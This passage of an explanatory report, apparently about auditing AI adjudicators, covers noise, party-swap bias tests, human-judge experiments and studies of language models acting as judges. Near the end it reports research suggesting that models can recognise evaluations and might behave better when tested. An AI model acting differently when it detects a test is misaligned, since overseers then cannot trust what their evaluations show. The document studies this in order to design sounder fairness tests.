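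Other results are more encouraging. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five recent models gave the same moral verdict on at least nine of ten reworded scenarios, though ten is a small sample. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) tested informal wording and other superficial changes to the text being judged. Informal wording changed 12% of a Llama model's verdicts but only about 2% of a GPT model's, and newer or larger models were generally more stable. Sensitivity to informal wording also matters for party neutrality, since Marszałek may write less formally than his customer.

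Replacing the model can change more decisions than rewording its prompt. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), one model gave the same verdict on 92% of conversations after the researchers changed its instructions, but agreed with other models on only 77% to 90%. Subasic and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the later GPT-5.1 on the same scale as before and found agreement of 0.82 on tasks with fairly objective answers and 0.25 on judging summaries. Upgrading the model will therefore probably change few decisions on claims that depend on a clear fact, and more on claims that depend on an overall impression.

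### Why temperature 0 is not enough

A model that always picks the most likely word can still produce different text from the same input, because its scores for each word can vary slightly between runs. Computers round numbers, and the order of addition affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant figures. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds up to 1,010.

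A model adds up a great many numbers for each word. To save time, the server processes requests from several users together in a *batch*, and the size of the batch can affect how the chips divide up the additions. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the resulting differences are tiny but carry through the rest of the calculation. If two words have almost the same score, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and therefore the rest of the text. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) reports an argument from the company Thinking Machines Lab that the calculation is often repeatable for a given batch, and that results vary because the batch changes. Marszałek's award could therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at the time.

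Engineers can prevent this. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes systems that produce identical output for the same input regardless of the batch, though this has some drawbacks. It helps in a dispute because an investigator can reproduce the original decision exactly. But if the system scored "upheld" only slightly above the alternative, the decision is still arbitrary if adding a comma to the file could reverse it.

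### One model for every case

Suppose 300 robbers all deserve 24 months, and the three judges sentence 100 each. One hundred robbers serve a year too long and another hundred serve a year too little. The errors cancel out in the total time served, but 200 people still serve the wrong sentence. If the model that always gives 34 months sentences all 300, everyone serves ten months too long. These errors all run in the same direction, so they add up to 3,000 extra months.

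A second opinion is unlikely to correct a shared error. If judges are drawn independently from a pool with no bias and a noise² of 96, the average of three sentences has an expected squared error of only 32. Averaging a hundred runs of the model still gives 34 months and a squared error of 100. Or suppose a trader brings the same valid claim on three platforms, each of which wrongly rejects 10% of such claims. If the platforms make their errors independently, the trader has a 0.1% chance of losing on all three. If they all use the same model and it makes the same errors each time, the chance is 10%.

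Economists and computer scientists call this situation *algorithmic monoculture*. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 paper by Kleinberg and Raghavan, which showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker but leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) found 142 pairs of employers that shared at least one screening model. Very few people had applied to two employers using the same model, so the harm in that data was limited.

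*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models tend to make the same mistakes, so using several of them helps less than it might seem. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite an estimate that nine leading models from seven families provide only about as much information as two independent votes. In the experiment by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, the three models agreed with each other 70% to 79% of the time but with the courts only 46% to 54% of the time. This gap may be partly because all three read the same summaries, which could have favoured one side.

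The operator can correct a shared error everywhere at once, which is an advantage. Subtracting ten months from every sentence would remove the model's error in the example, but no single adjustment would correct all three judges' sentences. Someone has to notice the error first, though, and a model that always gives 34 months shows no disagreement that would reveal it. When human judges disagree, their decisions show that at least some of them are wrong or that the law leaves them a choice.

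### Noise audits for AI adjudicators

The noise audit also works for AI adjudicators and is much easier to run on them. Because the model has no memory of earlier runs, an operator can measure occasion noise directly by repeating the same case, which is difficult with people. "Cheap talk" is also less of a concern, provided that the test uses the same software, prompts and settings as real cases. Repeated runs would show how much of the inconsistency that Hu and colleagues counted was only noise.

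Besides repeating identical runs, an operator auditing the system should reword the instructions, reverse the order of the evidence, make trivial changes to the parties' writing and test each new version of the model, and report the effect of each separately. Level and pattern noise hardly apply to a single model, but they do apply if the operator treats each version and each prompt as a different adjudicator. When small changes affect who wins, the system should send the case to a human. A majority vote of several runs would make the result more repeatable but would hide from the parties how close the case was.

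Neither low noise nor closeness to the average human judge shows that an AI adjudicator is accurate. To measure bias, an operator needs case files whose correct answers do not depend on anyone's sentencing habits or general impressions, such as a dispute over a fixed-price invoice where both sides agree that the contractor finished the work.

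## Changing only the party: human judges

Finding out whether Marszałek's name lowers the awards requires a party-swap test, because a noise audit of his file would not reveal it. Researchers have run such tests on real judges since the 2000s, mostly at training conferences, using short fictional cases called *vignettes*.

### One file in several versions

The researcher writes two versions of a file that differ only in a fact about a party, then gives each judge one version at random. If Ohio judges received one version and New York judges the other, a gap in the results might only mean that one state has harsher judges. Random assignment spreads harsh and lenient judges evenly across both groups, apart from chance differences, which the researcher can estimate.

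It might seem simpler to show every judge both versions. But a judge who reads the same roof dispute twice, first with Marsh and then with Marszałek, will probably guess the purpose and give the same answer. Each judge therefore usually sees only one version, which researchers call a *between-subjects* design. The drawback is that nobody can tell which judges the name affected, and ordinary disagreement between judges can hide its effect. If n₁ and n₂ judges read the two versions, and a proportion p of them uphold the claim, the gap between the groups has a 95% margin of error of roughly

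1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n₁ + p(1 − p)/n₂).

When p is one half, the margin is about 9 percentage points for two groups of 250 judges and about 36 for two groups of 15.

Researchers can also vary the law or the evidence in the same experiment. This is a *factorial* design, and with two versions of each factor it needs four files. Suppose that judges uphold the roofer's claim at these rates:

| | Work clearly finished | Work arguably unfinished |
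|---|---|---|
| Marsh | 90% | 55% |
| Marszałek | 85% | 30% |

The contractor loses 5 points for having a foreign name in the clear case and 25 in the doubtful one, an average of 15. He gains 35 points for finishing the work under one name and 55 under the other, an average of 45. The experiment therefore shows how much the name matters compared with the merits, and that the name matters more when the merits are unclear. Every judge's answer counts towards both averages, so measuring both effects takes no more judges than measuring one.

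### Sympathy for litigants

Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015), in *Heart Versus Head*, gave six vignettes to about 1,800 judges from the United States and Canada, most of whom saw only one. In one vignette, a Peruvian man had pasted a forged US visa into his genuine passport, and the judges had to decide whether this counted as forging an identification document. Half read that he wanted to earn money for his daughter's liver transplant. The others read that a drug cartel had hired him to track down someone who had stolen from it. His reason for travelling was not part of the offence, but 60% of the judges who read the cartel version ruled against him, compared with 44% of those who read the transplant version.

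The table shows how often judges ruled in favour of the party in this experiment and four others.

| Question for the judge | More sympathetic party | Less sympathetic party |
|---|---|---|
| Is pasting a forged visa into a real passport forgery? | Father of a sick child: 56% | Man hired by a cartel: 40% |
| Does a doctor's statement obtained after the arrest excuse possession of marijuana? | Accountant dying of cancer: 84% | Unemployed man with mild seizures: 54% |
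| Is it unconstitutional to strip-search everyone entering a jail? | Student protester: 84% | Armed robber: 50% |
| Should bankruptcy cancel a reckless credit card debt? | Debtor who visited a sick mother: 52% | Debtor who went on holiday: 32% |
| Should the court exclude drugs found after a disputed drug test? | Marijuana user: 56% | Heroin user: 45% |

In the sixth experiment, judges set punitive damages against a factory owner who had poisoned a lake. The median award was $1 million if he lived in the judge's own state and $1.5 million if he lived in a neighbouring one. In the Minnesota version, the outsider also crossed a state border to dump the chemicals, which some judges might have considered worse. Wistrich and colleagues therefore had the polluter cross a border in every version they used in New Jersey and Ohio. Awards there still tended to be higher against outsiders, but the differences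 were small.

Some comparisons showed no clear effect. Changing the debtor's name from Jared to Janice made no significant difference. Canadian judges who specialised in criminal trials excused the two marijuana defendants at almost the same rate (76% and 74%), although New York's criminal judges showed a gap of 43 points. In an early version of the strip-search case, Ohio appeal judges ruled for a Catholic nun less often than for a robber (48% and 63%), but there were so few judges that the difference could easily be chance.

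Having the plaintiff sue on behalf of everyone affected may reduce the effect. In the strip-search experiment, the judges had to decide whether the policy was lawful for everyone, so the plaintiff's character should not have mattered. The gap between the student and the robber fell from 34 points to 14 when the plaintiff sued on behalf of all arrested people, perhaps because judges thought more about the others their ruling would affect. This reduction was only marginally significant.

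### Race

In *Does Unconscious Racial Bias Affect Trial Judges?* (2009), Rachlinski, Johnson and colleagues tested 133 US judges. Each judge took the Implicit Association Test, which measures how much faster people sort words and faces when white faces share a key with good words and black faces with bad ones than when the pairs are swapped. Most white judges were faster with the first pairing, while the black judges showed no clear preference on average.

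The researchers then tested for an effect on decisions. Before presenting two cases about young offenders, they flashed words on a screen too briefly for most people to read. Half of the judges saw words associated with black Americans and the rest saw neutral words. The choice of words made no overall difference to the punishments. Judges with a stronger white preference were somewhat harsher after the race-related words, but that result fell just short of the usual threshold for significance in both cases. The judges' predictions of reoffending showed no significant pattern of this kind.

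In another case, about a fight between two basketball players, the file stated the defendant's race. White judges convicted the black defendant 73% of the time and the white defendant 80%. Because the sample was small, the true effect could lie anywhere between about 24 points in the black defendant's favour and 11 points against him. Even an 11-point penalty would be smaller than the 20-point penalty Samuel Sommers and Phoebe Ellsworth found when they gave the same case to white people who were not judges.

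Black judges convicted the black defendant 50% of the time and the white defendant 92% of the time. This group had only 44 members, including 11 Latino judges whom the researchers had counted with the black judges. The victim was always of the other race, so the judges may have been responding to the victim's race as well as the defendant's.

Most of the judges indicated afterwards, by a show of hands, that they had guessed the study was about race. Rachlinski and colleagues think the white judges noticed the racial labels and corrected for their bias. If so, the experiment shows that judges can control a bias when something alerts them to it, but not that they do so in a busy courtroom. Judges may also overrate their self-control. Of 36 administrative judges at another conference, 35 rated themselves in the top half of the group at avoiding racial prejudice.

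Drawing attention to a party's home state can have the opposite effect. Klerman and Nash (2026) tested people who were not judges and found bias against an out-of-state defendant only when his residence was prominent enough for them to remember it. People may guard against racial prejudice without thinking to guard against favouring locals. However, Klerman and Nash conclude that the evidence is not "uniformly solid" (quoted in ELS Blog, *Experimental Evidence Related to Diversity Jurisdiction's Assumptions*, 2026).

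### A war-crimes appeal and a car accident

A one-page vignette gives a judge little law to work with. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) instead gave US federal judges (31, according to their later work) 55 minutes to decide a case adapted from a real appeal at an international war-crimes tribunal. They varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether a weak precedent supported the lower court's decision. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rate at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by about 45 percentage points between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy but did not mention the defendants' characteristics.

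With 31 judges, the margin of error is about 35 points, so a 45-point gap is unlikely to be chance. The true effect could still be far smaller, because only a very large gap can be distinguished from chance in a sample this size. The sample is also too small to rule out a substantial effect of the precedent, so the results are stronger evidence that the defendant mattered than that the precedent did not.

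Spamann and Klöhn (2024) report in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* that when 91 students at elite US law schools were given the same appeal, the precedent affected their decisions and the defendant did not. This was the reverse of the result for judges, so a party-swap test on students may be weak evidence about judges.

*Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022) reports a larger, preregistered experiment. Sixty-one federal judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law governed a car accident. The accident happened in Kansas and both parties lived in Nebraska, or the reverse. Half of the judges sat in an imagined Wyoming court, where a fixed rule requires judges to apply the law of the place of the accident. The rest sat in an imagined South Dakota court, where judges apply the law of the state with the "most significant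 relationship" to the dispute. The researchers also varied whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic, which made eight versions of the case.

This time Klerman and Spamann found no evidence that sympathy affected the decisions. The law also had little effect. They report that judges followed the Wyoming rule about 77% of the time, while fewer than half reached the result that South Dakota's standard seemed to require. Many awarded full compensation even where the law appeared to cap it. In a summary that Lutzi (2023) posted on a legal blog, the researchers describe some bias towards plaintiffs, whichever party was more sympathetic.

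These two studies are compatible. With 61 judges, the margin of error is about 25 points, so the accident study could have missed an effect as large as the 16-point gap in the forgery case. An ordinary car accident may also arouse weaker feelings than a war crime. Together, the experiments make it likely that sympathy sways some judges in some close cases, but they don't show how large the effect typically is.

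### Weaknesses of vignettes

As in most noise audits, judges may answer carelessly because their decisions have no consequences. Wistrich and colleagues reply that a real defendant would arouse stronger feelings than a written description of one. Both points are plausible, and experiments with vignettes cannot show which matters more.

The choice of cases probably makes the effects larger than they would be in judges' everyday work. Wistrich and colleagues acknowledge that they chose close or vague legal questions and contrasted very different people. They also gave judges few options, so one who pitied the cancer patient could not convict him and suspend the sentence. They expect judges to follow the law where it is clear.

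Many vignettes change more than one fact. The student and the robber differed in sex, age, occupation and criminal record, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. Even when only the name changes, a name that suggests a person's race may also suggest whether their family is poor. To avoid this, a researcher can use several names for each group, matched for the class they suggest, or state the race outright, though stating it makes the purpose of the study easier to guess.

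### Sympathy as lawful discretion

Some sympathy effects are legitimate. A sentencing judge is supposed to consider a defendant's motives, so the federal judges in the forgery experiment were entitled to give the father a shorter sentence than the cartel's man. Wistrich and colleagues also concede that the reason for a debtor's trip might be evidence of whether she planned to cheat the bank. They quote the British judge Lord Devlin, who thought it inhumane to ignore the merits when two results are almost equally defensible. Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2025), as quoted by Norton (2025), offers the broader defence that human judges can depart from rules that would produce bad outcomes.

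In *Why Choose?*, Maroney (2015) objects to the idea that judges must choose between heart and head. She accepts that the experiments show liking and disliking can sway legal rulings, but says they do not address the broader influence of judicial emotion. For example, a judge's anger at police misconduct may have a place in a ruling even if dislike of the defendant does not.

These defences work better for sentencing than for interpreting a statute. The federal judges could have shown the father mercy in his sentence, but they also interpreted the word "forgery" more narrowly for him. If an appeal court did that, the next man hired by a cartel could rely on its ruling, and if the cartel's man appealed first, the next father might go to prison. Pity for one party would then determine the law for people who have nothing in common with him. Another problem is that the war-crimes judges did not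 disclose their use of discretion in their written reasons, which leaves a party unable to challenge it.

### Party-swap tests for AI adjudicators

The design can also be used to test AI adjudicators, and its main statistical weakness largely disappears. A tester can show the same model both versions in separate sessions, with no memory carried between them, and so doesn't need to compare different adjudicators. If the tester runs each version 5,000 times, the margin of error is at most about 2 percentage points. The result also applies to the system that will decide Marszałek's case, whereas an average for 61 judges is weak evidence about the one he will get.

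Using a model also makes it practical to show that a party effect is small, which takes more than failing to find one. The tester first sets an *equivalence margin*, the largest party effect the operator will tolerate, and then checks that the whole range of uncertainty around the measured effect lies within it. For a margin of 5 percentage points and a claim that succeeds about half the time, this would take around 770 human judges per version, even if both groups gave identical results. A model can complete that many runs cheaply.

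The cases need to change, however. Thousands of runs on one file measure the effect of a name on that file only, so the tester needs many files, including clear and close cases and both mild and extreme contrasts between parties. The tester can change one fact at a time and then several together, and can vary the merits in the same experiment to catch a system that ignores the file entirely. The files should also be new and look real, because a model might recognise a published vignette from its training data or detect that it is being tested.

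The appeal to unstated discretion does not apply to AI adjudicators. An operator that wants hardship to count should include it in the list of relevant facts and specify which decisions it may affect. A tester can then check that a daughter's illness shortens the father's sentence without changing what counts as forgery.

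## Changing only the party: AI judges

Several research groups have run party-swap tests on language models, and their results seem to contradict each other. Some models ignored the sympathetic details that had swayed federal judges in a war-crimes appeal. Others gave a shorter sentence because the defendant had no savings. The disagreement comes partly from how researchers design and analyse the tests, and partly from what they ask the models to decide.

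### The test step by step

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) gives the condition for an unbiased AI judge as

E[s(T(x))] = E[s(x)].

Here x is the file and s is the score the judge gives it. T is a change that leaves the file's content and logic intact, such as a new surname, and E means the average. A tester can check whether a system meets this condition in seven steps:

1. List the facts that should not count, and the kinds of decision in which they should not count.
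2. Collect many files and make a pair from each by changing one listed fact and nothing else.
3. Run each version several times, in separate sessions.
4. For each file, subtract the success rate under one version from the success rate under the other.
5. Average these gaps across the files and calculate the uncertainty.
6. Correct for the number of facts tested.
7. Compare the range of uncertainty with an equivalence margin chosen before the test.

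Suppose a tester takes 200 roof disputes and runs each one 25 times as Marsh and 25 times as Marszałek. Marsh wins more often by 3 percentage points on average, and the gaps have a standard deviation of 20 points across files. The standard error of the average is

20 / √200 ≈ 1.4 points.

The gap is about twice its standard error. Chance alone would produce one this large less than 4% of the time, so the gap is statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold.

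The tester had set an equivalence margin of 5 points, and must show that the true effect is smaller than that in both directions. Allowing a 5% risk of error in each direction gives a 90% interval of 3 ± 1.645 × 1.4, or 0.7 to 5.3 points. The top of the interval is above 5, so the system fails. The true effect may well be smaller than 5 points, but the tester cannot yet rule out a larger one.

Treating all 10,000 runs as separate cases would shrink the standard error to about 1.0 and the interval to between 1.4 and 4.6, so the system would wrongly pass. Running the same file repeatedly gives a more precise estimate of how the name affects that file, but no information about how it affects other files.

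For the same reason, money is usually better spent on new files than on extra runs. If the average gap and the spread stayed the same, using 271 files would bring the top of the interval below 5 points and take 13,550 runs. To get the same result with the original 200 files, the tester would need 53 runs of each version, or 21,200 in all.

A small average bias can also hide large effects in individual files. If each claim has about an even chance of success, noise alone would give the gaps a standard deviation of 14 points with 25 runs per version. The observed standard deviation is 20 points, so the name's real effect must also vary between files, with a standard deviation of √(20² − 14²), or about 14 points. If those effects follow a bell curve, the name changes the chance of success by more than 10 points in about half the files, helping Marsh in some and Marszałek in others. The tester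 should therefore limit the spread of these irrelevant-party effects as well as the average bias.

Testers need to correct for multiple comparisons when the list of facts is long. If a tester checks 65 irrelevant facts at the 5% threshold, and the system ignores all of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 96%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of facts, so only p-values below about 0.0008 count as significant. An equivalence test doesn't need this correction if the system has to pass on every fact, because one large effect is then enough for the system to fail.

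Choosing the margin requires a judgement about harm that cannot be derived from statistics. A 5-point margin would allow people like Marszałek to lose 500 more of every 10,000 claims because of their surname. A 1-point margin would allow only 100, but with the same spread, meeting it would take at least 1,083 files even if the measured gap were zero.

### Sixty-five facts in Chinese criminal cases

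Hu and colleagues varied 65 facts about a case, which they call labels, while earlier work on bias in language models had covered nine at most. Their dataset, JudiFair, starts from 1,100 real Chinese judgments. The labels have 161 possible values between them, which makes 177,100 versions of the case facts. Twenty-five labels concern the crime, the defendant or the victim. The other 40 concern the procedure, including the judge's religion, the level of the court and whether it broadcast the trial online.

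Each of 16 models played a Chinese judge and returned a charge, a verdict and a sentence in months, without giving reasons. The researchers then calculated three measures.

*Inconsistency* is the share of cases in which the output changes when a label's value changes, averaged over labels and weighted by the number of usable cases. At temperature 0 it ranged from 7.5% to 58.8% across 15 models, with a median of about 17%.

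*Bias* is a consistent lean in the sentences. The researchers estimated it by comparing versions of the same case:

ln(sentence + 1) = case effect + label effect + error.

The case effect absorbs everything that stays the same between versions. Because the equation uses the logarithm of the sentence, the label effect is roughly a percentage change.

*Imbalanced inaccuracy* means that a model's errors are larger for one group than for another. If the real sentence is 150 months for both sexes, and a model gives men 100 and women 200, it is biased against women but equally inaccurate for both. If it gives men 150 and women 200, it is biased against women and also less accurate for them.

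At temperature 0, 14 of the 15 models showed significant bias overall, and 14 showed significant imbalanced inaccuracy. Hu and colleagues judged this by testing whether each model had more significant results than chance would produce. They made 96 comparisons per model, so at a 10% significance threshold, chance alone should produce about 10 significant results. Microsoft's Phi 4 had 39, while LFM 40B had 12, which chance could easily explain. The test assumes the comparisons are independent, but some share a reference version, so the evidence is probably a little weaker than it appears.

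The direction of the bias could differ even between models from the same developer. The table shows approximate changes in sentence length for two Chinese models, GLM-4 and GLM-4 Flash.

| Change to the defendant | GLM-4 | GLM-4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Female instead of male | 2.8% shorter | 5.7% longer |
| Ethnic minority instead of Han | 1.7% longer | 8.7% shorter |
| No savings instead of a million yuan | 5.4% shorter | 11.1% shorter |

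All of these results are significant at the 5% threshold except GLM-4's for ethnicity. But with around a thousand cases in a test, even a small effect can be significant. GLM-4's 90% interval for women runs from about 1.0% to 4.5% shorter, so this effect would pass an equivalence test with a 5% margin, while GLM-4 Flash's 11% reduction for poverty would not. A count of significant labels would include each as one bias, regardless of size.

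The files may also have exaggerated some effects. The researchers inserted plain statements such as "Judge has no savings", which no real judgment would contain. A model may give a detail more weight because it seems out of place. When an inserted statement contradicted the rest of the file, the prompt told the model to treat the statement as true.

The models tested with JudiFair were mostly small or medium-sized, did not reason at length before answering, and were all released by the end of January 2025. The sentences they gave differed from the real ones by more than five years on average. Hu and colleagues found that newer models were no fairer, but their sample covers only about a year of releases. JudiFair shows that bias was common among these models, and its method is still useful, but its results are poor evidence about the models an operator would choose today.

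### How noise hides bias

When Hu and colleagues raised Phi 4's temperature from 0 to 1, its inconsistency rose from 17% to 77%, and the number of biases they could detect fell from 39 to 12. Across models, they could also detect fewer biases when the answers were more random.

Most of the fall in detected bias is probably due to noise hiding the bias. If extra noise tripled the standard deviation in the roof test from 20 points to 60, the standard error would rise from 1.4 to 4.2 and the 3-point gap would no longer be significant, but Marszałek would be just as badly off. Some of the fall may be real, because temperature 0 can exaggerate a slight preference. Averaging many runs of each version would show how much bias remains.

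A developer could therefore improve a system's score on a significance test by making the system more erratic. An equivalence test removes this incentive, because noise widens the confidence interval and makes the system more likely to fail.

Hu and colleagues also found more detectable biases in models whose sentences were closer to those of real courts, which they attribute to the models learning the courts' own patterns. The models' tendency to be harsher on defendants with rural household registration, as Chinese courts are, gives this explanation some support. But a more accurate model may also be less noisy, which would make its biases easier to detect.

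### Models that ignored sympathy

Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o the war-crimes appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had given to federal judges. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. This was the same pattern as the law students showed and the opposite of the judges'. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model behave more like the judges, but none worked.

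The 2026 paper *Silicon Formalism* used the car accident from Klerman and Spamann's experiment. The legal blog Lawtee, in *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, reports that GPT-5 followed the law in every case, while the 61 judges did so in only 52%. Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, though some other models did.

This is good evidence that GPT-5 could apply these legal rules, but weaker evidence that it is neutral. Sympathy had no detectable effect on the judges in that experiment either, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5 is less swayed by sympathy than they were. The 52% figure also counts any departure from the expected result as an error. In the imagined South Dakota court, where the law gave judges a flexible standard, some of those departures may have been legitimate discretion. The original experiment was also public before GPT-5 appeared, so the model's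 training data might have included descriptions of it.

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compares GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people, legal professionals and judges, using about 50,000 decisions from six experiments. People balanced the legal rule against the justice of the particular case. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to decide by justice.

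Asking the models for reasons or giving them precedents made little difference. They became somewhat less rigid when the prompt told them to consider sympathy for the litigants, or to predict a judge's decision instead of making their own, but they remained far more rigid than people. This suggests that their formalism is partly a response to instructions, so a test with one prompt may not show how a model behaves under another.

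### Party effects on guilt, sentences and damages

*Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, found that defendants' sexual orientation affected the sentences AI models recommended. Across 3,236 usable answers from six models, heterosexual defendants received longer sentences on average than LGBTQ defendants. The gap appeared mainly in cases where the context made orientation prominent. Adding general legal principles to the prompt reduced the gap but didn't remove it. None of the models' explanations mentioned sexual orientation, so an appeal body that read only the reasons would have seen no sign of its effect.

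*LLMs as Jurors* (Sun, Zappalà and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to repeat a mock-jury experiment about an alleged sexual assault. The 24 versions of the case differed in the defendant's race and social status, the number of allegations and the delay before the report, and each model judged every version 32 times. The models were biased against white defendants, as the human mock jurors had been. They also judged guilt more likely when there were several allegations, but this is harder to call a bias because a pattern of similar accusations can be evidence.

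The models gave a higher average probability of guilt than people did (64% against 59%) but convicted less often (21% of cases against 49%), apparently because they required more certainty. A tester should therefore measure the decision the live system will issue, because a fact might change a model's estimate of guilt without changing its verdict.

Prestige also had mixed effects. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) gave five models short cases and averaged ten usable answers per version.

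| Comparison | Models | People in earlier research |
|---|---|---|
| Damages against a prestigious company, relative to an ordinary one | 1.6 to 3.1 times as high | 3 times as high |
| Extra prison time for a doctor who stole from patients, relative to a receptionist | 3 months less to 13 months more | 8 months more |
| Increase in the rated likelihood of a death sentence, on a 10-point scale, if the expert came from Ohio State and not Yale | 0.1 to 0.6 points | 1.5 points |

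These figures are weak evidence for any one model. Each comparison used only one story, and the awards varied widely. Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards in the company case ranged from $20 million to $325 million, so an average of ten awards is very uncertain. Some of the changed facts may also have been relevant. Employees of a prestigious company may have lost higher salaries, and a doctor who steals from patients arguably betrays more trust than a receptionist who does.

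Some models also refused to answer certain versions, and Liu left those refusals out of the averages. A party-swap test should count refusals as outcomes, because excluding them can hide unequal treatment. If a system declined to decide 30% of Marszałek's files and 5% of Marsh's, the remaining awards could match perfectly even though Marszałek was left without a decision more often.

The result of a consistency test depends heavily on which facts the researchers treat as irrelevant. In *Analyzing LLM Sentencing Variability in Theft Indictments*, Struniawski, Kozera and Konopka (2025) asked two older models to sentence shoplifters under Polish law and varied the defendant's gender, the number of children and the value of the stolen item. They treated all three as legally irrelevant and found significant differences, particularly for women with children. But under the Polish criminal code,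 courts must consider the extent of the harm and the offender's personal circumstances. A model that gave the same sentence for stealing 1,000 złoty and 10,000 złoty would do well on this test even though it ignored a difference in harm that a judge should consider.

### Why the results differ

Differences in discretion probably explain much of the contrast. In the car accident case, a legal rule or standard pointed to one state's law, and GPT-5 only had to apply it. The Polish theft statute allows anything from three months to five years in prison, so a model can add six months for an irrelevant reason without breaking any rule. This fits the earlier finding that models are more consistent when they choose between two options than when they give a rating.

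A model's response may also depend on which fact about the party changes. Judgments and textbooks may have taught it that lawyers should set aside stories about a defendant's cruelty or kindness, while race or sexual orientation may trigger what developers have taught it about discrimination. The harsher treatment of white and heterosexual defendants would be consistent with overcorrection, but people in the original mock-jury experiment also treated white defendants more harshly. Sun and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues in which models convicted speakers of African American English more often, although the prompts never mentioned race. Stating a defendant's race can therefore have the opposite effect from suggesting it through dialect, so the two need separate tests.

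Instructions can create party effects too. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) told 20 recent models to play jurors with political leanings from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. Each of 500 invented criminal cases had two possible defendants, one who fitted a common stereotype and one who contradicted it. Across 432,000 decisions, nearly all the models favoured the stereotypical defendant when that defendant's background matched the juror's politics, and otherwise favoured the other defendant.

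The models may only have been acting out the characters Wu gave them, so the study doesn't prove that they would be partisan without a role. But averaging over all the jurors could have cancelled out the effects. An operator who gives an adjudicator a personality, perhaps to make it sound approachable, should test it with that personality.

Wu's results also cast some doubt on the idea that emotion doesn't affect models' decisions. Between 68% and 86% of decisions stayed the same after the defendant made a personal statement, but 15 of the 20 models became harsher on average. Some jurors took remorse as an admission. The statements also contained arguments about the facts, so not every change of verdict was a response to something irrelevant about the defendant.

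Models differ even on the same files, as GLM-4 and GLM-4 Flash did. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes selecting a model for legal work as a choice among competing philosophies of contract. Results for one model therefore can't establish that AI in general is formalist or biased.

### Impartial or blind

A model that ignores sympathy may be impartial, or it may be missing something the law requires it to consider, depending on what it is deciding. Suppose Marszałek files his photographs of the roof two days late because his daughter was in hospital. If the rules admit late evidence for a good reason, her illness is relevant to whether the adjudicator should consider the photographs, but not to how much the customer owes.

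An adjudicator that ignores the illness in both decisions would pass a party-swap test on the award and still treat him unjustly. A tester can detect this by adding pairs of cases whose outcomes should differ. If the chance of admitting the photographs is 20% both with and without the hospital letter, the system is insensitive to the merits, even if its awards are neutral.

Posner is uneasy about AI judges that decide cases formalistically. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he noted in an April 2026 lecture that law students decide in a similar way and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He also argued that models learn from the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in published opinions, and have no access to the motives and institutional pressures behind it.

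The comparison with students is a weak argument, because their inexperience doesn't make them wrong about a particular appeal, and the judges' sympathy for a war-crimes defendant may have been the mistake. His point about published opinions is stronger. If judges quietly soften harsh rules and then write as though the rules required the result, a model trained on their opinions will learn the rules without the softening. It may then decide cases more harshly than the legal system ever has.

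That is a reason to write down the exceptions for an AI adjudicator. Telling the model to "be fair" is a poor way to restore mercy, because the models Katz and Zamir tested abandoned the rules when told to decide by justice. An instruction that hardship may excuse a missed deadline, but may not change the sum owed, leaves the model less room to favour sympathetic parties. It will not cover every hard case, and a human should decide those that the rules' drafters clearly failed to foresee.

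### Bias outside the laboratory

A simple test case can make a system look fairer than it is. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks had models decide which job applicants to interview. With simple prompts and an instruction not to discriminate, the models treated applicants almost equally across race and gender. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company from its careers page and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, several leading models favoured black applicants over white ones and women over men, by up to 12 percentage points.

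The models' written reasoning didn't reveal the bias, and anti-discrimination instructions no longer prevented it. Karvonen and Marks brought the gaps below 2.5 points by finding patterns of internal activity associated with race and gender and neutralising them while the models were running. This method requires access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial services usually lack.

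The gaps found in hiring may not appear in roof disputes, since hiring is not adjudication. But a real dispute file is also long and detailed, and an operator may add instructions, such as to scrutinise claims strictly, so a test without such detail and instructions is testing a different system from the one that decides cases.

Models may also recognise a test. In 2025, Needham and colleagues asked models to judge whether 1,000 transcripts came from evaluations or from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the evaluation as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. If a model behaves better when it notices a test, which this result does not prove, a fairness test would measure its best behaviour. A larger sample would make that measurement more precise but would not remove the bias.

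Party-swap files can be easy to recognise as tests. "The defendant is homosexual", as an isolated remark in a burglary report, suggests a study of discrimination. A surname changed throughout a real file is much harder to spot. An operator can copy recent cases, swap the names, and run the copies through the live system without issuing the decisions. It can also run unchanged copies and compare the results with the original decisions. A difference beyond ordinary noise would suggest that something about the test is affecting the system.

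### What a party-swap test can establish

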